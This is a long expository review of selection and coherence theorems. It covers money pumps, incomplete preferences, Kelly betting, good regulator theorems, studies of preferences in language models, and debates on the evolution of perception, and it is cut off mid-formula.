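The worry about base models is weaker than it was. As Levine notes, the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, but their successors browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects. And if "agent" means only something that takes in observations and chooses actions, a base model arguably qualifies already, with text as its observations and the next piece of text as its action. The wider category of artifacts also includes things as different as a brain and a decimal number, which have few interesting properties in common. A useful theorem about artifacts would therefore need further assumptions about the tasks they perform, and might end up looking much like a theorem about agents.

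DragonGod compared selection theorems to a result about sorting. Each comparison between two items has two possible answers, so $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$ starting orders. Five items have 120 possible orders, and six comparisons can distinguish at most 64, so any program that sorts five items by comparing them needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. This holds regardless of who wrote the program or what computer runs it. DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold however an AI system is built.

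The comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limits of such results. The bound doesn't apply to programs that sort whole numbers by their digits, because they don't compare items. It also sets a minimum number of comparisons without determining how a program is organised. Mergesort and heapsort both come close to that minimum by quite different steps, so the bound is a better model for behavioural constraints than for structural ones. DragonGod also concedes that sorting is unusual, because researchers often lack tight lower bounds for interesting problems.

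### What followed

About two years after the post, Thomas Kwa commented that he had seen little research into selection theorems since, and suggested that the problem might be too hard for the field at that stage. The *Selection Theorems* index page on the forum LessWrong fits this impression. It lists eight posts from 2022 but only one from 2023, and several of the later entries explain theorems that other people had proved.

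Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove one of those theorems in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They show that an agent with low regret under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, roughly a map of what affects what. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* (2024) presents this result as a contribution to Wentworth's agenda, which it sums up as proving that agents selected under some criterion have some property.

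More formal results of this kind followed in 2025 and 2026. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem about goal-conditioned policies, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended it to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random. Nayebi, whose paper has "selection theorems" in its subtitle, credits Wentworth. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues study an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state.

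Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much information an optimal policy gives about its environment. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that choose an action from the current state alone. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is the best one in an equal share of them, so learning which is best gives $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. For 10 states and 4 actions that is 20 bits, whereas a full description of the environment needs 360 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about what form a world model takes inside the agent.

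| Result | Filter | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence theorems | No other strategy is strictly better | Fixed bets, a money-like resource, no internal state | Acts as if maximising expected utility |
| Kelly rule | Long-run growth of wealth | Repeated independent bets of any share of wealth | Acts as if maximising expected log wealth |
| "Gooder regulator" theorem | Good control with little stored information | A sufficiently varied range of tasks | Stored information is equivalent to probabilities over states |
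| *Robust agents learn causal world models* | Low regret under many changes to the environment | Actions affect the score directly, not through other variables | Approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Bounded failure rate on all goals up to a given depth | Fully observed, unchanging environment; no randomness in the policy | Policy determines approximate transition probabilities, but not if goals are only immediate |
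| *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* | Competence across many goals | Allows hidden states and random choices | A model is still recoverable, but less accurate for random policies |
| Nayebi | Low average regret on prediction tasks | Enough tests with a clear right answer | Memory separates histories that need opposite bets |
| Yamin and colleagues | Near-optimal in every environment and for every goal | A shared state where the environments need different actions | Memory differs between environments at that state |
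| Harwood and colleagues | Optimal for one reward function | Fully observed; all environments equally likely beforehand | Policy carries $n \log_2 m$ bits about the environment |
| Brennan and colleagues | Long-run growth of a lineage | Shared conditions, all-or-nothing reproduction | Actions match the frequency of rewards |

Wentworth expected most of the core ideas to merge eventually into a few fundamental theorems, perhaps even one. That hasn't happened, though some of the recent proofs share a technique. Richens et al. and Nayebi both give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and work out a probability from what it chooses.

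## Does selection produce agents that maximise a utility function?

Selection sometimes produces agents that maximise a utility function, though usually only in the sense that an observer can describe them that way. The usual argument that selection favours utility maximisers relies on the coherence theorems, which prove less than people often suppose. The case is stronger in betting and markets, because the selection process there determines which utility function the survivors appear to have.

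### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
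- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorem is not about losses or exploitation, so it gives no reason by itself to think that competition removes agents who break its conditions.

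The complete class theorem does involve losses. One policy *dominates* another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the circumstances.

Suppose a farmer can plant rice, which yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, or millet, which does the reverse, or oats, which yield 4 tonnes either way. Half a field of rice and half a field of millet yield 5 tonnes in any year, so planting only oats is a dominated policy. Oats also never have the highest expected yield, because whatever the probability of a wet year, either rice or millet has an expected yield of at least 5 tonnes.

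But the farmer's payoffs are already numbers, and any two numbers can be compared. As Thornley notes, the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so nobody can use it to argue for them.

### Money pumps

Philosophers try to fill this gap with money pumps. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes these as arguments that an agent who violates some condition would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face.

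For example, a collector owns stamp A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. A dealer offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The collector accepts each time and ends up with stamp A again but $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

The agent must know what is coming, since otherwise the loss might be due to ignorance instead of bad preferences. The conclusion is not a theorem in the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is, because it depends on assumptions about how the agent plans. Gustafsson gives money pumps for all four conditions, but Thornley observes that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether a money pump can establish completeness.

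### Being describable as a maximiser

An agent that fits the mathematics still need not contain a utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a recipe that turns any policy into a maximiser. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, let

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

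The policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. On this account the wall-following robot maximises a utility function that rewards it for making exactly the turns it makes, whether or not it ever leaves the maze. A creature that lies on the ground twitching is a maximiser too. Shah concludes that coherence alone gives no reason to expect an intelligent system to pursue goals. (Shah treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument, which this one does not touch.)

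The recipe works because it lets utility depend on the whole history. If the collector's utility could depend only on stamps and money, no utility function that values money would fit the three trades. So a coherence argument can't predict anything without a premise about what the agent values.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can rationalise its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the program works by weighing money against gym access, and weighs them differently in each comparison, something inside it is in conflict, even though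 an observer could say it prefers this exact sequence of deals.

Grace lists three ways such a conflict might be resolved. The program might correct itself, its makers or a selection process might favour a more consistent version, or consistent rivals might outcompete it. Grace expects the result to look like the original program with a steadier exchange rate between money and gym access, since there are few ways it could come to love peculiar sequences. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

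This seems a good but limited answer to Shah. It requires the agent to have something like preferences, and the argument from selection also requires a score that depends on outcomes. Training that scores only the result of a race will penalise a policy that drives in circles, but training that rewards a close match to recorded human driving will reproduce the circles if the humans drove in them.

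### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a rule for repeated betting in which selection needs no help from an argument about rationality. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each of a long series of even-money bets and stakes the same fraction $f$ of current wealth every time. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and over many bets the logarithm of wealth grows at an average rate of

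$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, so the best fraction is 0.2. The table gives the results for a gambler who starts with $100 and makes 100 bets. "Typical" wealth is what the gambler has after 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake | Growth of log wealth per bet | Typical wealth | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.020 | $749 | about $5,000 |
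| 50% | −0.034 | $3.34 | about $1.4 million |
| 100% | unlimited loss | $0 | about $8.3 billion |

Staking everything on each of the 100 bets maximises expected wealth and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but it ends in ruin unless the gambler wins every bet, which has a probability below one in $10^{22}$. The conditions allow infinitely many utility functions over money. In the long run, wealth grows fastest for gamblers who act as if their utility were the logarithm of wealth, whether or not anyone ought to value money that way.

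The survivors do not need to calculate a logarithm. For even-money bets, the best fraction of wealth to stake is twice the probability of winning, minus one. A gambler who knows the probability can apply that formula without a utility function. If the probability is 60%, a gambler who stakes a fifth of their wealth out of habit does just as well without knowing it, as long as the probability stays the same.

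Which strategy comes out ahead also depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose a million gamblers stake all their money on every bet and another million stake 20% of theirs, each on a separate series of bets. After ten bets, only about 6,000 of the reckless gamblers have any money left, but together they hold roughly four times as much as all the careful ones. After 30 bets, probably none of the reckless gamblers has any. A firm that promoted its richest traders after ten such bets would be promoting reckless ones who were likely to go broke soon.

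### Do markets favour accurate beliefs?

Economists have long argued that in markets, traders with mistaken beliefs lose money to traders with accurate ones. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) examined this argument in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* Their traders already maximise expected utility, so the paper examines which maximisers survive.

In a complete market, traders can buy insurance against every possible event, or bet on it. Blume and Easley proved that if the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's survival in such a market depends only on patience and beliefs. In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index

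$$s = \ln\beta - D,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight the trader gives to consumption in the next period relative to this one, and $D$ measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Traders with less than the highest index see their share of consumption shrink towards zero.

Suppose the economy depends on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this and another thinks the coin is fair. For the mistaken trader,

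$$D = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020.$$

This is also the Kelly gambler's growth rate, because someone who believed the coin was fair would offer even odds. If both traders are equally patient, the accurate one takes over. But if the accurate trader has a $\beta$ of 0.95 and the mistaken one has 0.97, the mistaken trader's greater patience gives it an advantage of about 0.021, slightly larger than the disadvantage from its error, so it takes over instead.

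Attitudes to risk do not affect this result, although they determined the outcome among the Kelly gamblers. One reason is that Blume and Easley's traders also choose how much to save. In incomplete markets, where some risks cannot be traded, attitudes to risk can matter again, and traders with accurate beliefs can do worse than those without. For instance, a trader who is too optimistic about an investment may grow richer than a rival with accurate beliefs by saving more. So even when success is measured in money and every trader tries to maximise utility, whether selection favours accurate beliefs depends on which contracts exist.

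### Systems with several utility functions

A market of utility maximisers need not behave like a utility maximiser itself. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth traces this to the distribution of wealth, an internal state that prices do not reveal. Suppose a market consists of a bold trader and a cautious one. The bold trader holds most of the money after a boom, and the cautious one does after a slump. The market as a whole may then hold different investments at the same prices, depending on whether a boom or a slump came before.

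In Wentworth's simplest example, an agent prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best. If it has a pizza with only one of the toppings, it won't swap it for a pizza with only the other. No utility function over pizzas can represent these preferences. If the two single-topping pizzas had equal utility, the agent would be willing to swap them, and if one had more, it would swap in one direction. Yet nobody can drain the agent's money through repeated trades, because its preferences never go round in a circle.

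A committee of two members, each with a veto, reproduces the behaviour. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. If we list the pepperoni member's score first, plain pizza scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a change only if neither score falls, so it will add a topping but never exchange one for the other. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles, although some need many members.

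He also argues that we should expect such systems because competition selects against losing resources but not against having preferences that depend on the past. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a speaker called N objects that systems with such preferences pass up available gains. A firm that never loses money but misses many opportunities may still lose to a rival that takes them.

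### Can an agent keep its incomplete preferences?

The pizza agent violates the completeness condition. DragonGod's review of *Selection Theorems* lists three unrealistic assumptions of the coherence theorems: that preferences are complete, that they never change, and that they don't depend on the past.

A gap in preferences is easy to mistake for indifference, so Thornley uses small improvements to tell them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, but if one pot gains a dollar, they will always choose that one. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may also have no preference. If adding a dollar to the egg does not change that, they have a gap. Forcing them to choose does not remove the gap, because they may choose arbitrarily.

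Thornley then considers a money pump, due to the philosopher Ruth Chang, that seems to make agents lose money if their preferences have gaps. The agent can take the egg with a dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so it might move on and then take the egg alone, giving up a dollar for nothing.

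The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't require it. Thornley's agent avoids it by never choosing an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. After passing up the egg with the dollar, it takes the album. Following this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which choices are coming and it can reason backwards from them. An agent can therefore avoid every money pump of this type without maximising expected utility.

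Thornley traces the opposite belief to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who he says confused a lack of cycles with transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, its preferences aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle for a dealer to exploit.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* suggests taking an agent whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility and looking for a way to pump money from it, or for money it would pass up. Wentworth and David Lorell made the second kind of argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which revised Wentworth's earlier view. They argued that committee members with vetoes would gain by agreeing in advance to a deal that would make the committee act like a single maximiser.

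Suppose two offers are equally likely. One gives the pepperoni member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the mushroom member, and the other does the reverse. The committee would veto either offer when it arrived. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. Refusing both offers leaves each of them with 0, so always vetoing is a dominated policy.

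The deal works only if the members make it before they know which offer is coming, cannot back out afterwards, and each expect to gain. If the offer that favours pepperoni had a 90% chance of coming, the mushroom member would expect to lose 0.6 by accepting every offer. The members could instead agree to accept that offer only one time in five, chosen at random, and always accept the other. The pepperoni member would then expect to gain 0.44 and the mushroom member 0.12. If every likely offer favours pepperoni, no deal is possible, because the mushroom member would get nothing in return.

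In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen disputes that incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, and when several are acceptable, it rules out any that another plan strictly beats. He proves that this rule avoids dominated plans when the agent knows what will happen, and in a wide range of cases under uncertainty.

The two equally likely offers show how much of this is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's argument. The committee has four simple plans:

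| Plan | Pepperoni member's expected gain | Mushroom member's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both offers | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only the one that favours pepperoni | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the one that favours mushrooms | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Petersen's rule excludes only the last plan. Each of the others maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so an observer will always find a utility function that fits what the agent does. But the agent's preferences did not determine the weights, and it could have followed any of the three plans.

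Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. If the agent meets options it has not considered before, its earlier choices can restrict its later ones. Petersen proves that this effect has a permanent limit and that some gaps in the agent's preferences always remain.

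These proofs establish that a capable agent can keep incomplete preferences, but not that training would produce one. If gaps in an agent's preferences don't affect its performance, selection favours neither removing nor creating them. This matters for Thornley's proposal to build in such gaps deliberately so that an AI system would accept being shut down.

### Preferences in language models

Researchers can test some of this on language models, which developers train on text and human feedback without specifying a utility function. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program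 chose the most informative ones to ask about. The researchers presented pairs in both orders and asked each question repeatedly.

They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome $i$ varies randomly around an average $m_i$ with variance $v_i$. To predict how often outcome 1 beats outcome 2, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}.$$

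The normal distribution turns $z$ into a probability, which is 50% when $z$ is 0 and rises towards 100% as $z$ grows. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A close fit means a single ranking, with some noise, accounts for most of the answers.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their answers fitted the utility model better. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled outcomes in threes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened less than 1% of the time in the largest models, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin toss.

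Von Neumann and Morgenstern require more than a ranking without cycles, because preferences between lotteries must also satisfy independence and continuity. Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries separately and found that larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences of leading models changed a good deal with the format of the question, and that the models responded erratically to prompts meant to steer them. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han compared the general principles that four models endorsed with their choices in specific situations, and found that small changes to a prompt often reversed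 the choice. A utility function fitted to a model's answers to one style of question may therefore predict little about its answers to another, and even less about what it does when carrying out a task.

Selection for coherence may not explain the models' low rate of cycles either. Their training did not include money pumps. They learned from text by people who mostly agree that a pet parrot is better than a terminal illness, and a model that imitates those people well would reproduce much of their ranking.

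The experiment also cannot show whether the preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but their prompt requires the model to choose. An even split between two outcomes could mean that the model is indifferent or that its preferences have a gap. It could also come from a model that always answers "A", since averaging over both orders of the options would turn that habit into an even split. Thornley's extra dollar would help separate these cases. An indifferent model should reliably choose whichever outcome comes with the dollar, while a model with a gap might still split its answers.

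## Does successful control require a model of what is controlled?

A system can control something well while containing very little that could be called a model of it. Having to use the same stored information for many different tasks pushes a system toward having one. The stronger claim, that all good control needs a model, comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

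### The good regulator theorem

The claim is also the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their examples of regulators include an airport control tower and the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at a steady temperature. The system is in some state $S$, the regulator takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

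$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm. On a cold day, a room is at 20°C with the heater on and 10°C with it off. On a warm day, it is at 30°C with the heater on and 20°C with it off. If someone tosses a coin each day to decide whether to turn the heater on, the room is at 20°C half the time, 10°C a quarter of the time and 30°C a quarter of the time, so its temperature has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If they turn the heater on only on cold days, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero.

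Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing in the same state, so its action is a function of the state. In any given state, an optimal regulator can randomize only between actions with the same outcome. If the outcomes differed, shifting probability towards whichever is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable. Conant and Ashby remove the remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity. They call the regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

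Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than the title of their paper. Suppose builders insulate the room so well that it stays at 20°C every day with the heater off. A heater with its switch jammed at "off" is then an optimal regulator. It does the same thing whatever the weather, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection, pointing out that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and a deterministic policy can be constant.

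In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that the proof tacitly assumes the regulator can see the state itself. A regulator that simply copied the state to its output would count as a model too, even though it would not have had to infer anything.

A low-entropy outcome can still be a bad one. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city where the streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only some of the time, so the regulator gets the most predictable outcome by doing nothing. Another reader replied that "good" here means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes the theorem less relevant to agents with particular goals.

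Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. They still conclude that model-making is now "compulsory" for designers and that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. Their theorem doesn't support either conclusion, since a jammed switch meets the theorem's conditions.

### The internal model principle

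Conant and Ashby thought poorly of control by error, in which the regulator acts only after something has gone wrong. A cow that relied on it would generate heat only after its blood had cooled, whereas a real cow also senses cold air at the skin and reacts before its blood cools. But engineers often use error feedback, and in 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out what such a controller needs to eliminate the error eventually. Their internal model principle is roughly that a controller can completely cancel a class of disturbances only if some part of it can generate signals of the same class.

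Suppose a hill slows a car by $d$ km/h and the cruise control opens the throttle enough to add back $u$ km/h, leaving a shortfall of $e = d - u$. A simple controller makes the correction proportional to the shortfall, say $u = 4e$. If $d$ is 10, the car settles at a shortfall of 2 km/h. The shortfall can't settle at zero, because the correction would then be zero too.

Integral control keeps a running total of the errors:

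$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.5\,e_t.$$

If $u$ starts at 0 on the same hill, the shortfall is 10, then 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on towards zero. The correction settles at 10 and stays there, even with no error left to sustain it. The hill's effect is constant, and the controller's internal model of it is a number that stays constant by itself.

It covers only constant disturbances. If the hill keeps getting steeper, so that $d$ rises by 1 km/h at every step, the same controller settles at a shortfall of 2 km/h. Removing that shortfall requires a second running total, which lets the correction keep growing even when the error is zero.

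This conclusion is about the controller's inner workings, which the good regulator theorem leaves open. But the model is no more complex than the disturbance. The running total records only the size of the current hill's effect, not any information about roads, gradients or where the next hill is.

The principle also depends on strong assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines a later, more abstract version, which assumes that once the system is on target, the controller runs without reacting to what it controls. Integral control meets this condition on a steady hill, because an error of zero adds nothing to its running total of error. A controller fails the condition if it must keep responding to gusts of wind to stay within a margin around its target.

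A further assumption is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice. Without it, they can still prove that the controller, when on target, mirrors the whole system in simplified form, including the controller itself and not just the environment.

### Models that depend on the observer

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated or robotic creatures, have made many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator, including these agents, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

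The observer first chooses which joint states of the agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of these good states that the system never leaves once inside. The observer then interprets each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off when the reading reaches 24 and on when it falls to 20. An observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees while the heater is on, and between 20 and 25 while it is off. These beliefs are consistent because the new range contains the true temperature after every reading.

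A different observer who considers only the temperatures that occur once the cycle has settled can attribute narrower beliefs to the thermostat, 20 to 23 degrees with the heater on and 21 to 24 with it off. Both interpretations satisfy the theorem, and nothing in the thermostat makes one more correct than the other. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They hold that a model depends on the observer as much as on the system, but that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

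The theorem holds so widely because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in, so the detective's beliefs depend closely on what has happened. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start by building a model. The useful question is then what would make a regulator more like the detective.

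### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth answered this in 2021 with a two-step repair. He first gives the regulator some data about the system instead of the state itself, and has it maximise expected utility. The best action then depends only on the *posterior distribution*, the probability of each state given the data. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts as if it had calculated the posterior and discarded the data. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, this result still describes only the regulator's behaviour and implies nothing about its internal structure.

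The next step adds a delay. The regulator receives data, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which decision, or "game", it faces. It then has to act using only the summary and the new information.

For example, suppose a robot inspects a bridge in the morning and gets its instructions in the afternoon. The bridge will either hold or collapse. Crossing earns 1 point if the bridge holds. If it collapses, the robot loses 1 point on a low-stakes job and 3 points on a high-stakes job. Waiting scores 0. The robot should therefore cross on a low-stakes job if the probability that the bridge holds is above 0.5, and on a high-stakes job if it is above 0.75.

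| What the robot sees | Probability that the bridge holds | Cheap job | Costly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| New steel | 0.9 | Cross | Cross |
| Light rust | 0.6 | Cross | Wait |
| Old paint | 0.6 | Cross | Wait |
| Deep cracks | 0.2 | Wait | Wait |

If every job is cheap, the robot only needs to remember "cross" or "wait". If a job might be cheap or costly, it needs three labels, because new steel and light rust call for different actions on a costly job. Light rust and old paint can share a label, since the points depend only on whether the bridge holds, and the probability that it holds is the same for both. Each label then matches one of the three probabilities, so anyone who knew the code could read the robot's posterior from its memory.

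Wentworth's theorem generalises this. Suppose that for any two different posteriors, some possible game has a different best action under each. A regulator that stored the same summary for both would sometimes play that game wrongly. If the regulator also stores as little as it can while still playing optimally, it won't use two different summaries for the same posterior. The stored summary must therefore be equivalent to the posterior, although it can be encoded in any way.

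The robot must face many different kinds of job before it has to remember the probability precisely. Suppose inspections could produce any probability between 0 and 1. With two kinds of job, the robot would only have to remember which of three bands the probability was in. With 99 break-even points, it would need 100 bands. It would have to keep the exact number only if the supply of different jobs were unlimited.

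The limit on memory also matters. A robot with unlimited storage could keep all its photographs of the bridge and, for each kind of job, look up the right action in a table indexed by photographs. Its memory would contain enough information to work out the posterior, but also much more, and no part of it would correspond specifically to the posterior. The theorem also assumes a separate summary to examine, so it constrains what goes through the bottleneck but not how the rest of the regulator works.

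Readers of Wentworth's post applied the idea to neural networks. The training data correspond to the morning's inspection, the network's weights are the stored summary, and each new input selects a game. One reader noted that real training data probably don't make every possible difference matter, and expected a network to store information about the world to the extent that training had made it relevant. That seems the right way to apply the theorem, though the proof requires optimal play and minimal storage, and real networks aren't guaranteed to achieve either.

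### Does evolution favour accurate perception?

A result from evolutionary theory seems to contradict this. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), compare two strategies for choosing between options that an animal knows only through its senses. The "Truth" strategy infers the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and picks the option whose inferred state has the higher payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the higher expected payoff across all the states that could have caused the sensation.

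In their example there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3 units of fitness, and the best food is the rarest. Given the first of two sensations, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given the second, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The Truth strategy considers only the most likely food for each sensation, so it compares the food worth 4 with the food worth 3 and chooses the first option, which has an expected payoff of 5. The second option's expected payoff is 6.6, because it is more likely to be the food worth 20. The Fitness-only strategy chooses the second option and drives Truth to extinction.

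Prakash and colleagues argue that this is typical. With $n$ possible sensations, they put the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates at $(n-3)/(n-1)$ or more, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities. This lower bound is a third for 4 sensations and about 98% for 100. They see the theorem as support for the *interface theory of perception*, associated with the psychologist Donald Hoffman, which holds that the senses hide reality the way desktop icons hide a computer's circuitry.

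The bound in their preprint comes from counting the pairs of favourite options as if all were equally likely. This probably overstates the advantage of Fitness-only. Both strategies use the same probabilities and payoffs, and they would always agree if each sensation had only one possible cause.

More importantly, the Fitness-only strategy uses the whole posterior distribution, which is also what Wentworth's regulator has to remember, while the Truth strategy keeps only the most probable state. The Truth strategy loses in the example because it acts on a best guess and ignores the alternatives, so the theorem gives no reason to expect agents to lack accurate information about the world.

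While the payoffs stay fixed, an animal need not calculate a posterior. A simple preference for the second sensation does just as well, so selection would not favor anything more complex.

### What changes when goals vary

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply that animals have many goals. They imagine a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. For laying eggs, it could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since both would kill the eggs. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it needs to tell those pools apart to find food.

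Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating evolution. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. They counted an agent's perception as accurate if every amount it saw as one colour was smaller than every amount it saw as the other. Each task had its own payoff for each amount, and the agents always knew which task they were doing. In each of 1,500 generations, the agents made 100 choices and reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks.

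Accurate perception came to dominate in 8% of the simulations with one task, 12% with 5, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

This accuracy is modest, since the agents could perceive only whether an amount was large or small. The result probably also depends on similar amounts usually having similar payoffs. If payoffs were unrelated to the order of the amounts, there would be no obvious reason for selection to preserve that order.

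Berke and colleagues kept perception fixed across tasks, and they argue that human vision works this way too. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. A defender of the interface theory could object that perception might change with each goal, so that the same pool looks different to a hungry frog and to one about to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that their view of perception is controversial and that their argument depends on it.

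Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, puts the two results into one mathematical framework. An animal has a fixed way of perceiving the world and uses it to estimate payoffs in a range of tasks. Perceiving two states $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the same has a cost that depends on

$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\big],$$

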